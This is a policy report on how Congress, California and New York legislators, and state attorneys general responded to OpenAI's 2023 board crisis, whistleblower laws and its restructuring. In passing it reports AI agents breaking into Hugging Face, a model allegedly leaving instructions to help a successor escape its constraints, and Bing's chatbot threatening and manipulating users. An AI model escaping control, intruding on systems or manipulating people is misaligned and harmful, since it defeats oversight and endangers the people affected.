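Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of such incidents, and Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) mentions no witness from OpenAI and reports that the hearing closed without agreement on what to do next. No public reply from OpenAI to the 16 questions has turned up, nor has any report that Hawley has sought a subpoena, which might require other senators' agreement.

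Neither Axios nor MeriTalk reports any link in Hawley's letter between the break-in and the 2023 crisis. That is a little surprising, because two years earlier he had pressed Toner on whether Altman gave his directors accurate information about safety. He could reasonably ask a similar question about 2026, namely what managers told OpenAI's safety committee about the agents, and when. His request for internal policies and procedures could lead him to the answer, but it is unlikely to cover the events of November 2023 unless he widens it.

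His earlier inquiry into OpenAI also concerned its products. In September 2025, two days after parents testified to senators about ChatGPT's alleged dangers to young users, he demanded documents from Altman on the risks to children and teenagers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025).

Hawley also has little time left as chairman. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. A Democratic successor might continue his work. In a letter dated the same day as Hawley's, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. But Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of planned investigations suggests that Democrats are focused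 on other targets. Its entries from 24 November to 1 December concern the chipmaker Nvidia, Google and contractors of the Department of Homeland Security.

### What sworn questioning could settle

A congressional letter got little out of OpenAI in August 2026. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and other House Democrats had sent the company 23 questions about its agents, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). OpenAI replied a week late. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar called the response "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for and had pointed him to material such as a blog post and a conference presentation.

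Congress treated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, very differently. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of affairs, including one with a Chinese executive who, US officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for him. On 1 December the leaders of two House committees questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

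Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of export rules, which he had previously denied. Huang also told lawmakers that he had been deleting messages, including some with the president, and promised to keep his messages from then on. But the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, complained that what they heard most often was "I do not recall" and "I don't know".

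Two days later Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. When Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, suggested subpoenaing Nvidia's directors, Elizabeth Warren looked on approvingly, according to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Warren, who had recounted Altman's dismissal in her 2024 letter, is due to chair the committee from January.

The comparison with Altman has limits. Congress had export controls to enforce against Nvidia and wanted to know what the president had done for Huang, whereas OpenAI's directors had publicly accused Altman only of not being candid with them. But it still shows that lawmakers can keep asking questions after a quick reinstatement, and that committees can arrange sworn testimony within weeks when they want it.

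The most useful question about OpenAI would be what Altman told the directors about safety procedures and which parts were wrong. Toner testified voluntarily in 2024, so she had to judge how much her confidentiality obligations let her say about this. A private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from complying with a congressional subpoena, so a committee could have required her to answer. OpenAI would then have found it much harder to complain.

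A committee could also ask when Altman learned of Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, since nobody established this at the September 2024 hearing. The answer would show whether he knowingly left the test out of his 2023 testimony. A letter to OpenAI is unlikely to produce an answer that binds him personally.

WilmerHale's full report would help as well. A committee could subpoena it and ask Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who commissioned it, why they published only a summary. OpenAI would probably object that its lawyers' work is privileged. Committees have long claimed they don't have to accept that objection, so the dispute might last months.

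Sworn testimony would not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much dishonesty, if any, a board should tolerate from a chief executive whom nearly all the staff want to keep.

### A matter for courts and attorneys general?

There is a good case for Congress not to judge who was right in the boardroom. The Supreme Court held in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress may not expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. An investigation must serve a legislative purpose, and it isn't obvious that settling a boardroom dispute does. State law governs the directors' duties, and a court can hear both sides under rules of evidence, without the pressure of Senate re-election or the five-minute limit on each senator's questions. A board that expected a hearing after every dismissal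 might also keep a bad chief executive for longer.

Attorneys general can also be more forceful than a senator. On the day of Hawley's hearing, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he had subpoenaed OpenAI over its agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported that Bonta has since sued the company, alleging that it failed to contain experimental systems, which OpenAI disputes.

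In practice, though, this argument is weaker for the dismissal itself. None of the ousted directors seems to have gone to court over it, and Musk's case ended over a missed deadline. The attorneys general of California and Delaware do not appear to have published findings on it either. If Congress leaves the dismissal to the courts and attorneys general, nobody may examine it.

I think Congress should stay out of whether Altman deserved to lose his job, but it has a legitimate interest in whether directors can get the truth about safety from the people they supervise. Federal policy increasingly depends on this. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that relies on "robust internal controls". A board that can dismiss the chief executive is about as strong an internal control as a company can have, but most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed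 Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days.

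## How did the crisis figure in state debates over AI safety bills?

California legislators made more direct use of the 2024 disclosures than Congress did that year. After OpenAI's staff complained that the law gave them too little protection, the legislators widened the whistleblower section of SB 1047, a major AI safety bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in 2025 he signed a narrower version of that section as part of SB 53. The 2023 crisis had no comparable effect. No committee analysis, speech or support letter found so far cites Altman's dismissal as a reason for a state AI safety bill.

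### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the state Senate, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). That was less than three months after the dismissal, but the dismissal cannot have prompted his work on the bill. He told an Assembly committee that he had published an outline in September 2023, under another number, to invite comments, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

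The bill covered only very large AI models, those that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Legislative staff thought this was about ten times the computing power behind any model that then existed. The final text, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), set these main duties for a developer:

- Before training a model, write a safety and security protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down promptly.
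- Do not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if it poses an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".
- From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance.
- Send the state attorney general a statement of compliance, and report safety incidents.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules.

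Wiener called this "light touch". He said people in the AI field had urged him to require a government licence for the most powerful models, and that he had refused. His bill was therefore less strict on licensing than what Altman had recommended to the US Senate in May 2023.

Chris Painter, then policy director of METR, told the Assembly committee that testing for the dangers in the bill took "single-digit weeks" and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. METR took no position on the bill. OpenAI had squeezed its final GPT-4o tests into a single week that spring, but the press had not yet reported this, so no legislator could have asked Painter whether a week was enough.

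### How OpenAI's staff changed the whistleblower section

SB 1047 included whistleblower protections before OpenAI's exit agreements became public. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes a section that would bar developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported violations to the attorney general. Vox published the terms of the exit agreement six weeks later, so the 2024 disclosures can't explain why the bill had a whistleblower section at all.

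But the April version protected only employees who had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's own rules. It did not protect an employee who thought a model was dangerous if the developer had followed those rules. Current and former OpenAI employees complained about this gap in their open letter of June 2024.

Two weeks later, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their bill analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), with three paragraphs from that letter. They wrote that the letter highlighted AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks, and that the bill sought to strengthen those obligations. The bill's whistleblower section had not yet changed. Wiener agreed with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand it, and the change probably came in the amended text of 3 July.

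Under the final version, an employee could report to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner that the developer was breaking some of the bill's requirements, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees could report such a risk even if there was no violation, as the letter's signatories had wanted.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the privacy committee, told the news site The Markup in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024) that she had helped add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. She also said protection "should not be limited to the known risks of advanced AI".

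Evidence this good that an event changed a bill is rare. Committee staff quoted the letter, the chair gave insiders' complaints as her reason, and within about a month the text changed in the direction the signatories had asked for. California's existing tradition of protecting technology workers who speak out may also have influenced the bill. A state law that took effect in 2022 lets employees talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. That tradition may explain why Wiener included a whistleblower section at all, but it is a much weaker explanation for the timing of the section's expansion.

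The signatories did not get everything, because SB 1047 protected only reports to state officials and not warnings to the public.

### Where the dismissal might have come up

The privacy committee's analysis comes closest to mentioning the 2023 crisis in a sentence that its staff copied from the open letter. The signatories did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the best-known structure of that kind, and its decision to fire Sam Altman had been reversed seven months earlier. The staff did not comment on the sentence and went on to discuss computing thresholds, shutdown rules and auditors.

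Elsewhere in the same analysis, staff used OpenAI to illustrate a drafting concern, that the company might escape the bill under the existing definition of "developer" by buying its own computing cluster. They also listed Altman and Ilya Sutskever among the executives who had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, without mentioning that Sutskever had since helped dismiss Altman.

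In April, the Senate committee's staff quoted Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate at length to show that AI companies already accepted safeguards like those in SB 1047. The quotations included his statement that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before its public release.

This was a fair use of Altman's words, because a legislator can hold an executive to a public promise without trusting him. But OpenAI's directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour less than five months earlier. The staff evidently either overlooked the accusation or thought it did not affect the value of his testimony.

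The remark that sounds most like a reference to the crisis came from Wiener, who argued that voluntary promises were not enough because, even if the companies meant to keep them, "we don't know who's going to be running these companies tomorrow". The previous November, OpenAI had replaced its chief executive twice in three days and then reinstated the original one. Wiener did not cite this, though it would have supported his point, which applies to any company. His argument also gave legislators a reason not to investigate the dismissal, since a law would bind OpenAI whoever ran it.

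Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of the youth group Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, told the same hearing that "trust in the largest AI companies crumbles". She didn't name OpenAI either. Three Assembly members then questioned Wiener at length. Jacqui Irwin asked about the harm in waiting and whether the state could hire enough experts. Josh Hoover asked about the opponents' concerns, and Joe Patterson asked about the late amendments and the risk of lawsuits. None of them asked about OpenAI's board.

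The Assembly held its final floor debate on the bill on 28 August and spent 15 minutes on it. The Senate spent two minutes on its final debate the next day. No mention of the dismissal has been found in either debate.

### OpenAI objects, and two former employees answer

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly's vote. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. Three weeks earlier, he had assured a group of US senators that OpenAI's staff were free to report concerns to any government agency.

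In the letter from OpenAI (2024), Kwon mainly argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate the most powerful models. He wrote that dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. He also warned that "a patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, one that would have given the US AI Safety Institute a firmer legal basis and two that dealt with research resources and education.

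Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener exaggerated slightly, since Kwon had objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board. But Kwon did not claim that any of the safety duties was unreasonable or impossible to meet, and he did not mention the whistleblower section, the exit agreements or OpenAI's own safety record.

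The next day, two former OpenAI employees brought up that record in a letter to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. William Saunders, who would testify to the US Senate a month later, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that they had resigned because they lost trust that OpenAI would "safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems".

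They supported this with a list of incidents, several of which were already familiar, including the exit agreements, the unapproved use of GPT-4 in India and the resignations of safety researchers. They added that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, had threatened users and tried to manipulate them. They also wrote that OpenAI had claimed to have strict security controls despite a major breach, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns.

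The list omits the dismissal, although Saunders and Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI during the crisis and were writing about honesty. Neither had been a director, and the board had never explained what Altman was supposed to have concealed, whereas most of the incidents they chose had been documented in the press. Leaving out the dismissal also avoided an argument over WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason for it.

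Their strongest arguments were their point-by-point replies to Kwon. They called the federal efforts he had cited "woefully inadequate" because none protected whistleblowers or stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that if Congress passed a serious law, it could override California's. They also noted that SB 1047 mostly required what OpenAI had already promised the White House voluntarily. They answered the warning that companies might leave California by pointing out that the bill applied to anyone doing business there, and that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the EU's AI Act without carrying it out.

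Saunders and Kokotajlo also pointed out that Altman had asked Congress for regulation and that OpenAI now opposed a milder version of it. Kwon could answer that Altman had asked for a federal agency, not a state law, but they had a fair response, that Congress had shown no sign of creating such an agency.

Their example from India is less convincing as an argument for this bill. Kokotajlo told The Markup that if SB 1047 had been in force in 2022, it would have prevented the unapproved test or led an employee to report it promptly, but this is doubtful. GPT-4 took far less computing power to train than the bill's threshold, so the safety duties would not have applied to it. An employee could have reported the test as a danger only if they had reasonable cause to believe that GPT-4 might cause a disaster on the scale the bill described. The Assembly committee's staff judged such a disaster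 from GPT-4 "Possible, but unlikely". Moreover, Microsoft carried out the test, a fact that Saunders and Kokotajlo left out of their letter.

The India test is still good evidence for their broader claim that a company's internal procedures can fail when a large launch is at stake. They acknowledged that none of the incidents had caused a catastrophe. They said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system, and SB 1047 was meant for later models.

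### Did the other opponents answer the argument from OpenAI's conduct?

The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the whistleblower provisions in their lengthy letters to lawmakers. Google declined to comment when a Markup reporter asked about those provisions.

Opponents concentrated on cost, liability and open-source software, which developers publish for anyone to use and modify. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing their models openly if they could be blamed for what others did with them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's technological lead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked the governor to veto the bill, which the business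 lobby called "premature" and a duplicate of federal work.

Some opponents disputed the danger. In the spring, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained of "imagined threats of machines run amok". Senate staff answered by quoting the industry's own leaders on the risk of extinction. This was a good reply, but it did not show that the bill's tests would work.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the amount of computing power used to train a model was a poor guide to the harm it could do, since small models could be dangerous and large ones harmless. It also wanted the state to wait until the US AI Safety Institute had finished its standards. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener rejected this claim, which arose because the bill then made it perjury to lie to the state about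 a model's design or testing.

The bill's critics in Congress included prominent California Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. On 15 August she and seven colleagues from the state's delegation urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him in its current form. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also opposed it publicly. In OpenAI's letter, Kwon quoted Lofgren and cited the others.

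Ro Khanna was one of the eight. In November 2023 he had said that OpenAI's board should explain its concerns about Altman, and had favoured a federal agency that could license AI. In a statement on 13 August 2024, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also cited, he said he appreciated the purpose of SB 1047 but thought it would be ineffective and would hurt small businesses. Supporting federal licensing is compatible with opposing a particular state bill, but there is no sign that his unanswered questions about OpenAI made him more willing to support a state law that would apply to it.

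An opponent could accept everything Saunders and Kokotajlo had written about OpenAI and still think SB 1047 was a bad bill. OpenAI's exit agreements had no bearing on whether 10^26 calculations was a sensible threshold, or whether a small company would lose access to open models, so opponents did not need to discuss OpenAI's conduct when arguing about those issues.

The California Democrats in Congress did need to discuss the OpenAI crisis when they argued that federal efforts were enough, because those efforts relied heavily on voluntary commitments. If OpenAI would rush its tests to meet a launch date, the value of its commitments was in doubt. No reply from them on this point has been found. They were also asking California to wait for Congress, where, Wiener told the Assembly committee, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had just announced that he saw nothing significant on AI moving.

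OpenAI's letter didn't address whistleblowers, but the company referred The Markup to its spokesperson's earlier statement that company policy already let staff take concerns to any government agency. That suggests the whistleblower section would have required OpenAI to change little. But a company can change its policy at any time, and the exit agreements had shown why employees might want a law instead.

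### The veto

In September 2024, 113 current and former employees of OpenAI and other leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it on 29 September, twelve days after Saunders and Toner testified in Washington.

According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the law could give the public false confidence. He accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

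None of these reasons concerned whistleblowers or OpenAI's behaviour. The governor neither accepted nor rejected what Saunders and Kokotajlo had told him about their former employer. Wiener could therefore bring back the whistleblower section without contradicting him.

### What survived into SB 53

In the spring of 2025, Wiener's new bill, SB 53, contained SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed this version of the bill for a hearing on 8 April.

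The whistleblower protections and CalCompute may have survived because they were the parts of SB 1047 that had drawn the least opposition. The large companies had barely mentioned the whistleblower section, and even the Chamber of Progress had praised CalCompute. OpenAI's whistleblowers may also have made the protections hard to drop, since the exit agreements had made it embarrassing for an AI company to argue publicly against protecting its staff.

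The rest of SB 53 came later and from a different source. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy for the most powerful models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025, the group recommended that the state require developers to disclose more about safety. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) still listed the bill's subject as CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers. By September, the subject was "large developers". The committee's staff began their new analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), with SB 1047, the veto and the expert group, whereas a year earlier they had begun with OpenAI's employees.

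The analyses of SB 53 and the experts' report do not appear to mention Altman's dismissal. The influence of the 2024 disclosures is easier to see in the text of the law, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees of the developer and of its contractors and subcontractors | Employees of a frontier developer whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
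| Who can receive the report | The attorney general or Labor Commissioner | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
| What danger counts | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
| How large the harm must be | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or comparable harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
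| What violations count | Breaches of certain safety duties | Breaches of the law's transparency duties |
| Main duties on developers | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no unreasonably risky release | Published safety framework and incident reports, with no required audit, shutdown capability or ban on release |

SB 53 kept the most important idea from the summer of 2024, that an employee can report a grave danger even if her company has broken no law. It also improved on SB 1047 by protecting reports to federal authorities and to managers. Someone with a concern will usually tell a manager first, and retaliation often begins then.

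SB 53 is much narrower in other ways. A July 2025 draft covered contractors, but the final version does not. The limit on which employees it covers matters even more. Saunders told the US Senate that security weaknesses would have let hundreds of OpenAI's engineers steal its most advanced models. SB 1047 would have protected any engineer who reported such a weakness with reasonable cause to think it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 protects an engineer's report of the danger only if managing such risks is part of her job.

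She may have another option because SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. If the company had promised in its framework to control access to its models and failed to do so, it would have violated state law, and California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations. This is probably the part of SB 53 that best addresses the rushed tests of GPT-4o. A developer that commits to a particular test and skips it now breaks the law, but employees have much less to report if the developer commits only to vague "extensive testing."

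SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports the law protects, but it does not prohibit non-disparagement clauses in general, so it would not have abolished OpenAI's exit agreement. Someone who had signed the old agreement could warn the attorney general about a catastrophic risk and still lose her equity for criticising the company to a newspaper. The law also does not specify whether someone who has already left still counts as a covered employee, which matters because OpenAI imposed its agreement on people who were leaving.

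### New York, Illinois and California's later bills

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Early drafts included protection for employees who reported dangers, but the sponsors removed it before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

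Removing the whistleblower protections probably made little difference to employees in New York, because the state's general labour law already protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. The law also covers former employees and many independent contractors, so it is broader than SB 53 in those respects. Its main weakness for this purpose is that OpenAI and most of its staff are in California.

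No reference to the 2023 crisis has turned up in the records of two AI safety bills, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, or of two California bills still under discussion in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 would have independent bodies assess AI developers' safety, and AB 1405 would set rules for AI auditors.

Toner had made a similar recommendation to the US Senate in September 2024, when she suggested that a public authority license auditors. SB 1047 already provided for the state to accredit auditors in the version that the California Senate considered that April, so the similarity does not show that her testimony led to these bills.

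The New York City Council heard testimony from recently departed employees of AI laboratories in October 2026, and no mention of the 2023 crisis has turned up from that hearing either. By then, former employees could cite more recent events, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents three months earlier.

### What the directors would hear

One little-noticed part of SB 53 bears on the problem OpenAI's old board described. The largest developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. They must share those reports, and the company's responses, with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that they need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing.

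The final text of SB 1047 had a similar requirement, though there is no evidence that anyone drafted it with Altman's dismissal in mind. It could have helped in a situation like the one Toner described, in which the chief executive gave directors inaccurate information about safety procedures, because directors could have compared that information with warnings from staff. In 2022, an employee who knew about the test in India could have used such a channel to tell the board.

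SB 53's reporting channel works only if employees trust it enough to use it, and it covers only the most serious dangers. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not specify what a chief executive must tell the board. It does little for a director who wants to warn the public. Toner was not an OpenAI employee, so a law like SB 53 would not have released her from the confidentiality that limited her answers to Hawley.

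## Did lawmakers invoke the crisis when OpenAI restructured?

None of the lawmakers' statements on the restructuring found so far cites the 2023 crisis. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business, the same control that the directors had tried to use when they dismissed Altman. A group of nonprofits and labour leaders linked the plan to the crisis in a petition to California's attorney general. The one California bill aimed at the plan lost its original purpose in ten days.

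### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

OpenAI wanted a structure that investors would accept. Its lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a letter titled *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature of OpenAI's Assets* (2025), that many potential investors had stayed away because the capped-profit arrangement did not offer conventional shares. Those who did invest, they wrote, had made their money conditional on changes in the near future.

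OpenAI therefore planned to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, told Fortune (2024) that under any restructuring the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive "full value" for its stake.

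On 6 December 2024, Christopher Lamerdin, a California deputy attorney general, wrote to OpenAI that its founding documents "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to charity. He asked what the assets were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them (CalMatters, 2025). Meta, a competitor, urged Attorney General Rob Bonta to stop the plan. According to Khari Johnson of CalMatters, Meta argued that allowing it would let startups enjoy a charity's tax status until they began making money.

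Experts and former OpenAI employees also objected to the loss of control. In an April 2025 open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), they pointed out that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not to build it. A charity that has sold its control over the technology can do much less to ensure this, however rich it is.

All of these objections to the plan would have applied even if Altman and OpenAI's directors had not quarrelled in 2023.

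### The bill that ended up about liens

Diane Papan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, introduced AB 501. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) described the text she filed on 24 March 2025, which covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with combined revenue of at least $100 million in any five-year period and did not name OpenAI. The text would have barred such a nonprofit from selling assets with a total market value above $100 million, or from turning itself into a business corporation or a public benefit corporation. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB501* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 10 February, so Papan probably added this text to a bill she had already introduced.

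Supporters of AB 501 based their case on OpenAI's founding promise. In *New Bill AB 501 to Prevent OpenAI's Non-profit Conversion*, campaigners asked people to sign a letter holding OpenAI to its "legally-binding commitment" to build safe AI for everyone's benefit. They did not mention Altman's dismissal. The bill would have kept assets inside the charity, but it would have done little about the weakness the dismissal exposed, because it gave the charity's directors no new power over a chief executive or right to information from him.

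AB 501 might not have stopped OpenAI's eventual deal, either. OpenAI's lawyers later insisted that reorganising the subsidiary was neither a sale nor a conversion of the nonprofit. If the bill had become law, a court would probably have had to decide whether exchanging the nonprofit's old stake for shares in a new company counted as a sale.

On 3 April Papan removed all of this and replaced it with provisions on aircraft liens (creditors' claims against planes). She made no announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI's For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023 and signed the campaigners' letter, wrote about the change in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit has mysteriously been gutted*. His sources told him that the change was not a clerical error and that Papan's office had confirmed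 it.

Marcus also repeated a rumour that Altman had phoned Papan just before the amendment. He gave no evidence, and none has turned up since. No explanation from Papan has turned up either. She may have decided to leave the matter to the attorneys general, who were already investigating, but this is a guess.

AB 501 became law on 27 September 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026) gives its final subject as "Lawsuits, liens, and other encumbrances."

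### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, are law enforcers and did not need a new statute to act. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser.

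On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It would still create a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit's board would choose the company's directors. Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers also mentioned its talks with both offices and advice from civic leaders. The threat of AB 501 probably didn't cause the reversal, because the bill had been changed a month earlier to one about aircraft.

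The two attorneys general continued to press OpenAI that September in a letter to its board. They cited reports linking chatbots to recent suicides and reminded the directors that before benefiting humanity, OpenAI needed adequate safety measures "to not harm", according to Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025). They gave the harm its product might have done to children as an example of OpenAI failing in its mission.

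They announced their terms at the end of October. Jennings issued a formal statement that she did not object to the restructuring. OpenAI also signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), under which a San Francisco court would settle any disputes. The main conditions were these:

- The nonprofit's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
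- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell itself.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety and security committee stays with the nonprofit. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
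- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint the company's directors.

The notice period gives California time to go to court, but not a veto. The nonprofit's control also lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

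Neither Jennings's announcement nor the California memorandum mentions the 2023 crisis. Both rely on charity law concerning the nonprofit's purpose, its assets and its directors' duties. This was enough to get a result without the attorneys general having to argue about whether the old board had been right.

### Who could dismiss Altman now?

The California memorandum does not specify who can dismiss the chief executive. Under Delaware corporate law, that power usually belongs to the board of the company he runs, which is now the public benefit corporation.

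| | Until October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Structure approved in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the business | The nonprofit's board | The new company's board | The company's board, which the nonprofit's board appoints |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The nonprofit's board | The company's board | The company's board, whose members the nonprofit can replace |
| What investors hold | A right to capped returns | Conventional shares | Conventional shares |
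| What the nonprofit has | Full control, and profits above the cap | A stake, but no oversight | 26% of the company, power over its board, and a committee that can halt releases |

If the nonprofit's directors wanted to remove Altman and the company's board refused, they would first have to replace that board. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that they could do so "at any time, for any reason". The extra step may matter little, because the deal allows most of the nonprofit's directors to sit on both boards. But this overlap also means they may be supervising decisions they made as company directors.

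The conditions are strongest on product safety and would help less in a repeat of November 2023. If WilmerHale was right that the old board did not act over product safety, a similar dismissal today might not count as a safety issue, and the company's directors could weigh what it would cost shareholders. The nonprofit's directors would still owe their duties to the mission.

Kolter's access to information is similarly limited. He is entitled to what the company's directors receive, so he would probably not see anything a chief executive kept from them. No condition deals with the threat by nearly all the staff to leave for Microsoft, which reversed the dismissal, and it is hard to see how an attorney general could have written one that did.

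### Did the crisis show that control was too weak, or that it couldn't work?

The fullest argument from the 2023 crisis came in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature of OpenAI's Assets* of 9 April 2025. The petitioners argued that, under tax and charity law, a charity may put its work into a for-profit subsidiary if it keeps real control. They cited *St. David's Health Care System v. United States*, a 2003 federal appeals case about a nonprofit hospital that had partnered with a commercial chain. OpenAI's 2019 structure satisfied this rule on paper, but when the board tried to use its control in 2023, people with a financial interest "were able to overturn" its decision. The petitioners concluded that Bonta had to step in because the board could not protect the charity's assets by itself.

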